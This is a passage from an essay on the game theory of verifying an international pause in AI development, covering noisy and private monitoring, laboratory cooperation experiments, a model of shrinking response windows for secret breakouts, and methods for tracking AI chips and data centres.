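Evidence from real cartels fits the theory only in part. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, reviewed studies of the Joint Executive Committee, an 1880s railroad cartel whose price wars economists have often used to test Green and Porter's model. Ellison (1994) found that the railroads had colluded more successfully than earlier estimates suggested. But he also estimated that their punishments were too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which shouldn't happen in the model. The cartel apparently survived some real cheating as well as false alarms.

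### Finding out who did it

The herders' alarm doesn't show which of them defected, so retaliation has to hurt both. They can reduce the waste by drawing lots after each alarm and retaliating for one season with a probability of about 0.28. That would be almost exactly enough to deter a defection that gains 1, and the agreement would be worth about 97.5. Joint retaliation can't do better with this alarm, because the herders must lose an average of g × q / (p − q) per season, which is 0.25 here, however patient they are.

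Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a folk theorem for players who share noisy public signals, which shows when this loss can be made to vanish. Roughly, any way of cheating has to change the odds of the signals, and cheating by one player has to change them differently from cheating by another. The signals can be arbitrarily noisy, provided the players are patient enough.

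The herders' alarm fails the second condition, because it sounds with probability 0.5 whichever of them defects. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that if the evidence points to one player, the others can punish that player by taking its future benefits for themselves, but if it doesn't, they can only punish by destroying benefits that everyone would have shared. For an AI agreement, this favours separate evidence about each party's data centres over a general sign that someone is training a bigger model.

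Knowing who cheated also helps with the objection that the parties may agree to call off retaliation, which applies even when monitoring is perfect. Suppose the alarm has sounded and the herders are about to defect forever. Each can expect 0, but could expect 52.6 if they agreed to start cooperating again. If both know in advance that they will agree to this, an alarm has no consequences and each gains by cheating. When retaliation lasts only one season, they are less tempted to forgive but still have a reason to, since skipping it would bring each herder about 9.2.

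The solution is a punishment that the victim would not want to waive. Suppose the herders know that B cheated. B must now restrain for one season while A grazes freely, after which both go back to restraining. A earns 11 that season instead of 10, so A has no reason to forgive B early. B loses 1 that season but regains cooperation afterward, so accepting the punishment is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 to B. If B refuses, A keeps defecting and B faces the same punishment next season, so refusing is worth only 0.9 × 89 = 80.1, and B accepts. The punishment also deters cheating, because cheating is worth 11 + 0.9 × 89 = 91.1 to B, less than the 100 from honest restraint.

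Game theorists call agreements that survive this kind of bargaining "renegotiation-proof". The example assumes that everyone knows who cheated. With the shared alarm, neither herder would agree to do penance, since each could blame the other.

### When each side sees only its own signs

The argument so far assumes that the alarm is public. Both herders hear it, so they start and stop retaliating together. Rival governments are more likely to have private signals, such as their own satellite pictures and informants' reports, and to be reluctant to share them with each other.

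Retaliation is harder to coordinate when the parties see each other poorly. Suppose A sees a suspicious sign and retaliates, but B has shown restraint and seen nothing wrong. B will take the retaliation for an unprovoked breach and may retaliate in turn, so that a misreading leads to a real conflict.

A more basic problem is that A may not retaliate at all. If A expects B to show restraint, as B would in a cooperative equilibrium, A should conclude that the suspicious sign is a mistake. If the two herders' signs are statistically independent, A also can't use its own sign to infer what B saw, or therefore what B will do next. A then has no reason to retaliate, and if B can predict this, B can cheat without risk.

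Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds in almost all two-player games with private signals, as long as each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need to talk to each other or share a random device like the herders' lottery. So two sufficiently patient rivals can, in principle, sustain cooperation even when their evidence about each other is private.

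I would be wary of building a treaty on it.

But with independent signs, A will vary its response to what it sees only if it is exactly indifferent between retaliating and continuing to cooperate. The future payoffs that keep A indifferent depend on the exact discount factor, and no government knows its own, let alone its rival's. Cavounidis and colleagues asked which equilibria survive if the players know that everyone is patient but not how patient. They found that in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signs, only constant defection survives.

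The herders' simple plans for a public alarm don't have this weakness. One season of retaliation deters cheating that gains 1 if δ is above about 0.26, and permanent retaliation does so if δ is above about 0.20.

Communication can make up for much of what is lost when parties have private rather than public evidence. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) shows that if players can talk, a folk theorem holds under a fairly weak condition on their signals, even though their messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. The theorem covers payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a one-shot equilibrium, including the payoffs from mutual restraint on the meadow.

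*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies both kinds of result to companies that promise to tell each other about cyberattacks. Every company benefits from the others' reports, but reporting its own breaches can hurt its share price and reputation, so none would report if they interacted only once. Nobody can fully verify that a report is complete. Naghizadeh and Liu showed that sufficiently patient companies can sustain honest reporting if a rating system publishes a noisy assessment of each one. Without such a system, they can sustain it by sharing their private beliefs about one another on a common platform. These results are theoretical and don't show that companies actually do this, but AI developers who promised to report safety incidents would face much the same incentives.

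### How much information patience can replace

The classic folk theorems fix the quality of the signals and then let the players become as patient as necessary. That is little help to parties whose patience is limited. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary and proved a limit on how large a temptation any equilibrium can control:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

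The variance is included because players can be rewarded or punished in the future only if payoffs differ from one round to another. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the odds of each signal, and it gives most weight to signals that are rare when everyone complies. For the herders' alarm it is about 1.8. Raising the detection rate to 90% would bring it to 7.1. Cutting false alarms to 2% instead would bring it to 11.8, because an alarm that rarely sounds without cause is strong evidence of cheating when it does sound.

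The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. A separate public signal reports each player's move correctly with a fixed probability. The paper's formula implies that if the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the signals are right 60% of the time, both players can cooperate in at most 73% of rounds, counting early rounds more heavily. If the signals are right only 55% of the time, that maximum falls to zero, and δ has to rise to 0.975 to bring it back to about 75%. So when the signals' edge over a coin toss halves, the players can discount the future only about a quarter as much if they are to cooperate about as often.

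These figures are upper limits, and real equilibria may fall below them. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the limits still apply if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do. An international agency that pooled everyone's evidence could spare the parties the confusion of private signals, but it couldn't raise cooperation above the limits without new evidence. They also showed that with separate public signals about each player, cooperation is possible if detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ and no signal is extremely rare.

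In the standard models, checking on each other more often doesn't help the parties, because two effects cancel out. Monthly reviews leave less time for a cheat to profit than annual ones, but a month of noisy evidence is also a weaker basis for judging whether someone cheated. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this in a laboratory market with noisy prices, varying how long participants had to wait before they could change their output. Quick reactions normally make collusion easier, but this advantage disappeared when monitoring was noisy, because people who can react quickly may also start punishing after too few signals.

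Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that when each player's conduct is subject to independent noise, the information needed for cooperation grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. Collective retaliation also becomes practically useless, because one member's conduct hardly affects whether the group retaliates. Large groups therefore need penalties aimed at individual offenders. Their example is Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 producers and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules instead of starting a price war.

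Two governments or six companies are nowhere near that size, but the problem appears even in small groups. If each of six honest companies has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm in a given round, there is a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. If everybody resumed racing after any alarm, the pact would be suspended much of the time.

### Noisy games in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave like this. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points and mutual defection 16. A lone defector got 28 and the other player 15. In the noisy versions, players saw only a shared number instead of each other's choices. It varied randomly around an average of 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one defected and 16 if both defected.

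The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% for constant mutual defection to 100% for constant mutual cooperation. The middle column shows the most that players could earn in a symmetric equilibrium based on the shared signals.

| Treatment | Theoretical maximum | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 100% | 84.5% |
| Low noise | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Medium noise | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| High noise | 0% | 46.7% |
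| No signal at all | 0% | 27.0% |
| Perfect monitoring, new partner every round | 0% | 41.8% |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, as the theory predicts. Even at the medium noise level, the students got more than two thirds of the available benefit, although the noise had a standard deviation of about 5.7 and one player's defection caused a shift of only 2. Most of them seem to have used a simple rule, cooperating if the latest number was above some cut-off and defecting if it wasn't, which is closer to brief retaliation than to permanent collapse.

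The 46.7% under high noise is weaker evidence. It wasn't significantly different from the result with a new partner every round, where retaliation is impossible, so it probably reflects a general willingness to cooperate with strangers. Aoyagi and Fréchette also chose payoffs that favour cooperation. Governments may not be as willing to cooperate with a rival.

Fudenberg and colleagues used a different kind of noise. Their 384 participants chose to cooperate or defect, and in the main treatments the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Participants cooperated 49–61% of the time when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32% of the time when the payoffs didn't.

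Noise made people slower to punish. After a partner's first defection, participants in the noisy games with cooperative equilibria kept cooperating 63–77% of the time, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. They also returned to cooperation somewhat more often after it broke down. Many waited for two defections in a row before retaliating, and in these games the cooperative strategies earned more than the uncooperative ones.

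If two players each copy the other's last move, a single error can set off a long run of retaliation. Players who let the first error pass avoid this. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an error rate of 1/16 did no visible harm to cooperation under the most favourable payoffs. Participants cooperated 82% of the time, compared with 78% when there were no errors, but only 59% of the time at an error rate of 1/8. FORRT's public record of replications lists a successful replication of the study by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

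Private signals hindered cooperation less in the laboratory than in theory. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, noisy public and noisy private information in the same underlying game. Participants sustained cooperation in all three, and their strategies were more lenient and more complex when the information was noisy.

Punishment that costs something to inflict did worse. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner had groups of three play 50 rounds of a game. In each round, members could contribute to a common pot and then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the records of contributions were accurate, stronger punishment left groups better off. In another version, the record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time. Ordinary punishment then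 left groups worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment raised contributions, but paying for it used up the benefit, so groups ended up about as well off as with no punishment.

Participants in all these experiments risked little by being lenient with each other, because one unanswered defection cost them a few cents. A government would risk much more by being lenient if it thought its rival might use the time to build a decisive lead.

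## When a single secret breach could decide the race

The herders could retaliate against a cheat only in a later season. If one season of cheating could win the whole meadow, the cheat might have no retaliation to fear.

Suppose the herders see every breach, but only once the season is over. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 100 to each. A cheat earns 11 now and has a probability z of taking over the meadow for good. Control would bring in 20 a season, as much as both herders earn together. If the takeover fails, the other herder defects forever and the cheat earns nothing more. Cheating is then worth 11 + 180z, so the threat of retaliation deters it only if z is below about 0.49. If control of the meadow were worth 100 a season, z would have to be below about 0.10.

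Many people think advanced AI could offer such a prize. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* credits Bostrom with coining the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" suddenly enough to give whoever got there first a significant advantage. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes much further, putting the winner's period of monopoly at "near infinity" and concluding that each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before its rival does.

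If that is even roughly right, the response to a breach has to come before the breach succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development around the response window, which is the time between the start of a secret breach and the moment when answering it no longer helps. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long the window is, how it changes during the pause, and when it is long enough for two rivals to join voluntarily.

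### Four outcomes

Two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. One of them, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Either could secretly carry on. Gan gives the outcomes these values, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

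The payoffs are calculated from a few simpler values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that succeeds in advancing secretly (a "breakout") gets all of it. The probability of an AI catastrophe, which would wipe out everything of value, is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

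This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

### How much detection is enough

Gan then adds inspectors, who find a secret advance at a steady average rate of m per month. The chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country can restart its own program, and both get the open-race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2.

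A country that cheats successfully raises its payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2. Being caught lowers that payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. These are g and F in the condition for fines on the meadow, (y − x)F > g, with a false-alarm rate x of zero. The detection rate y must therefore exceed 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors can be far from perfect and still reach this rate within a 12-month window, because it requires only m = 0.0319, or an average of 31 months to find a breach.

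Each country must also expect more from cooperation than the 1.0 it would get from racing, or it won't join. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, so 27m must be less than 1.5, and m less than 0.0556. The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence reduces the payoff by 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64. Monitoring can therefore be somewhat above that minimum and still meet both conditions.

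Third, the threat must be credible. After a finding, the honest country gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it prefers to restart, and the cheat knows this.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but **if a government attempted a breakout anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time.** Even if the countries spent everything that cooperation is worth to them on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, each would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, for an agreement that gains it 1.5. A leader who is overconfident, or who wants control more than the rival supposed, could therefore defeat an agreement that meets the 32% threshold. For anyone who thinks that one successful breakout would be a catastrophe, this risk should outweigh the reassurance of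 a low threshold.

Even when all three conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it did on the meadow.

### Why time runs out

A pause in research doesn't stop either country from buying chips. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and the countries use it to serve customers and do safety research. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips to do it with.

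At the beginning, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and that source dries up as it gets closer. The follower then has to rely on its own research, which is slow at first but speeds up as its stock of chips grows. Gan takes this catch-up time as the response window for a breach by the follower:

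| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Inspectors with less time have to work faster, which costs more. At month 18.9, their window falls below 6.89 months, and deterrence starts to cost more than cooperation is worth. By month 24, the countries could still deter each other, but each would rather race than pay for deterrence.

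The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, would pause frontier development for five years. A fixed detection standard wouldn't work for an agreement that long. Finding a breach after ten months would be soon enough if it began on the first day, but too late if it began a year into the pause. Gan suggests standards that tighten over time, or an earlier scheduled restart. The model also implies that a cap on total compute would keep the time available for detection from shrinking, since only compute growth shortens it in the model.

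The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
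| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

With monitoring at half the cost, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so it would end before a breakout begun after that point could succeed.

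Matched safety research makes cooperation more attractive. Gan estimates that if the follower does as much safety work as the leader, the risk of catastrophe during a long pause falls by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out is then less tempting, the countries will give up more to prevent it, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Matched research seems to me the most promising term in the table, because each side has its own reasons to want it.

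The row on equal compute is most relevant to the United States and China if the gap between them is closing. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would close its six-month gap in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterrence would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries would never sign. At half that cost they could start, but Gan's equations imply that the agreement would last about five months.

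Better security would lengthen the window. If the leader halved the rate at which its ideas leak, the follower's initial catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months.

### When restarting is too dangerous

The threat to restart is credible in the main example because a race, though risky, leaves a 60% chance of survival. A race is much more dangerous in Gan's simulation of AI development, where the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. The 2.3% figure depends on the assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause that both countries obey leaves a risk of 79%.

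If a race had an 80% chance of killing everyone, a leader who discovered a breach would rather let the follower win than join the race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter a breach. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. For the first six months, the agreement would have to depend on trust or on some other penalty.

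Making AI less dangerous doesn't solve the problem either. If a full-speed program carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Other models give different answers about whether shared danger helps cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found something similar for risks that build up over time, although wonder weapons, preemptive strikes and even repeated play made his model less stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic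 Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The risk enters every player's payoff identically, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying.

That cancellation depends on the assumption in Gan's game that the risk doubles from 20% to 40% when a second country starts to advance. A government can therefore reduce the risk by holding back, which gives both countries a reason to pause but also makes a government reluctant to restart after a breach.

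### Mistaken alarms and invented payoffs

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would produce doubtful evidence, and a government would have to decide whether it justified ending the pause. With the payoffs in the main example, ending the pause is worth 1.0 whether or not the rival is guilty, because it sets off a race. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is guilty and 2.5 if it is innocent. So ending the pause is better only if the government is at least 79% sure of the breach.

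That is a demanding standard. The herders' alarm raised a suspicion of 5% to only about 21%. Raising it from 5% to 79% would take evidence about 71 times as likely under a breach as under compliance. A hidden data centre full of running chips might qualify, but an odd pattern of electricity use wouldn't. So the 32% is the chance of finding something close to proof, which is much harder than finding something suspicious.

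Mistakes would also make the agreement less valuable. If false findings ended one in ten honest pauses, and were just as likely when a country was cheating, cooperation would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. The countries would then pay for less monitoring, and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 16.

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are invented, with no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. If a government values control at 8 instead of 4, the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 32% to 50%, and the agreement fails at around month 11. With the other inputs unchanged, the required rate never goes above 70%, however much the countries want control, because a cheat who is caught loses a share of the same prize. I wouldn't put any weight on month 18.9 as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it needs only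 growing compute and a frozen gap.

The model also treats each review of the agreement as a one-time game, so a cheat who is caught too late goes unpunished and an honest country gets no credit for its record. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier. On the other hand, the model ignores that a cheat might give less weight to being caught later, or that a catastrophe might happen before the cheat is caught. Both would weaken deterrence, so the dates are the latest that the inputs allow.

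The most important assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the frozen leader after 12 months. If the leader waits until the scheduled end of the pause to restart, it still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If winning means finishing first, no breakout by the follower succeeds in this example. A breakout pays off only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's program.

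### Knowing how close the rival is

Inspectors who check that a rival has paused will probably also learn how advanced its AI is. Two earlier models suggest that knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous when no agreement holds.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

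For two teams with maximum enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capability between 0 and 2 | Capability between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low, but it then wins only if its rival is also weak, which is fairly unlikely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are highly capable. Public information is therefore usually more dangerous than private, though it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

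In that model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their version, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and it improves them more in a more decisive race. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races it is safer, because a state that learns it is far behind or far ahead has less reason to cut corners, and a close race no longer justifies as much risk. In their main illustration, public information becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

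The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use suggest that better information can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviets had only 4. Better information might have prevented some of that haste. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up in response. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate it but don't really test it.

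Neither model includes an agreement or inspectors, so neither shows that verification is harmful. In Gan's game, detecting breaches makes restraint possible. But if leads are decisive, the parties need intrusive monitoring most, and they also have the most to fear if it reveals that they are closely matched and the agreement later collapses. Negotiators therefore have a reason to prefer inspections that confirm compliance without revealing how capable the other side's AI systems are.

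### Leads that don't last

All of this would matter much less if no breach could decide the race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese developers to train on its models' outputs, involving more than 16 million exchanges. Some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those to factories and manufacturing know-how that are harder to copy than algorithms.

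The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could speed up its own improvement. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, and that limits on hardware and electricity would hold the leader back until its competitors caught up. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a leader could use even a brief advantage to do permanent damage. They concede that conquering a rival, or destroying its ability to do AI research, would secure a lasting win.

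Nuclear weapons might prevent a secret breach from deciding the race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep systems off networks. If he is right, even a state with a large lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

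If these arguments are right, z in the herders' example is small. A country that cheated would gain a temporary advantage and then face a rival that had stopped cooperating, so the threat of later retaliation would again deter cheating, even if z were not quite zero.

Rapid leakage also gives the leader less time to respond to a breach during a pause, because a follower can copy the leader's ideas sooner. Leakage therefore makes a breakout less valuable but quicker to carry out. Which effect is larger depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead, and nobody has good evidence on that.

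Governments will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state might attack to stop a rival's AGI program even if the decisive weapon it feared was impossible. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI, in which participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

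A country can also try to make its rival's lead less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The paper doesn't present this as part of an agreement to slow down. But a country that could absorb a surprise and recover would have longer to respond to a secret breach, and its rival would have less reason to attempt one.

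## What can be monitored in AI development

In Gan's main example, inspectors deter a secret breach if they have a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months and what they find is close to proof. No agreement has yet sent inspectors into AI data centres, so any estimate of their chances has to start from the traces that AI development leaves and who could detect them.

### What a verifier has to establish

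According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a verifier needs to know where the compute is, whether anyone is using it for a prohibited training run, and whether a test result belongs to the model it is supposed to describe. Most proposals start from chips because a large AI project needs thousands of specialised ones for months. Algorithms and data are harder to monitor because they fit on a disk, and so is electricity because it has many other uses.

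Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each party first declares its large data centres and what it runs on them. The verifier then has to check four claims:

- The declarations are accurate.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres aren't also doing undeclared work.
- No large undeclared data centres exist.

If all four hold, no breach on the scale of thousands of chips can be under way. But a cheat can choose whichever breach is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. The cheat's risk of detection is then only 20%, which is below Gan's threshold, and better equipment in the known data centres wouldn't raise it.

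Existing rules check very little of what can be monitored in AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary scheme. None had an independent way to confirm the compute figures that developers report. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

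The candidates for outside checks differ a great deal in readiness. This table relies mostly on Ansari's ratings, and on Baker and colleagues for the methods that depend on people:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each new chip | Near-term |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now |
| Power data | Large, steady loads | Usable now, for coarse detection |
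| On-site inspection | How many chips are present | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Pilot systems |
| Proofs about training | How a developer made a declared model | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach | Usable now, reliability unknown |
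| National intelligence | Almost any breach | Usable now, reliability unknown |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, uses a simpler scheme of oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. A site visit would presumably count as oversight, a cryptographic record of a training run as proof, and a network tap as infrastructure.

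### Finding the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A register could record each new chip's location from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

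Chips already in use are harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think records could account for much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips untraced, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it limited its search to large sites.

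Monitors could check roughly where a chip is. Servers at known locations would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip is close to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only as long as the chip's cryptographic key stays secret.

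The other approach is to look for data centre buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites have the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

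Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a method stops working its **enforcement breaking point**. For finding data centres, they estimate it at roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and they don't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s if somebody is. The 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public imagery, and intelligence agencies may do better.

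Whether that is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Proposals usually define the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, so if training keeps it 40% busy, a prohibited run would take this long:

| Limit on training compute | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
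| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could help a lot in detecting breaches of that limit today, because exceeding it within a year would require a very large site. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. A site far too small to stand out in satellite images could exceed that in a month. The treaty therefore calls for monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and these clusters would have to be found mainly by tracking chips.

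Monitoring will also become harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires. If a capability required 100,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, it would need only 10,000 in three years and four months. More powerful chips would bring that date forward, since the same compute would fit into a smaller building. This seems to be the most serious technical objection to verification.

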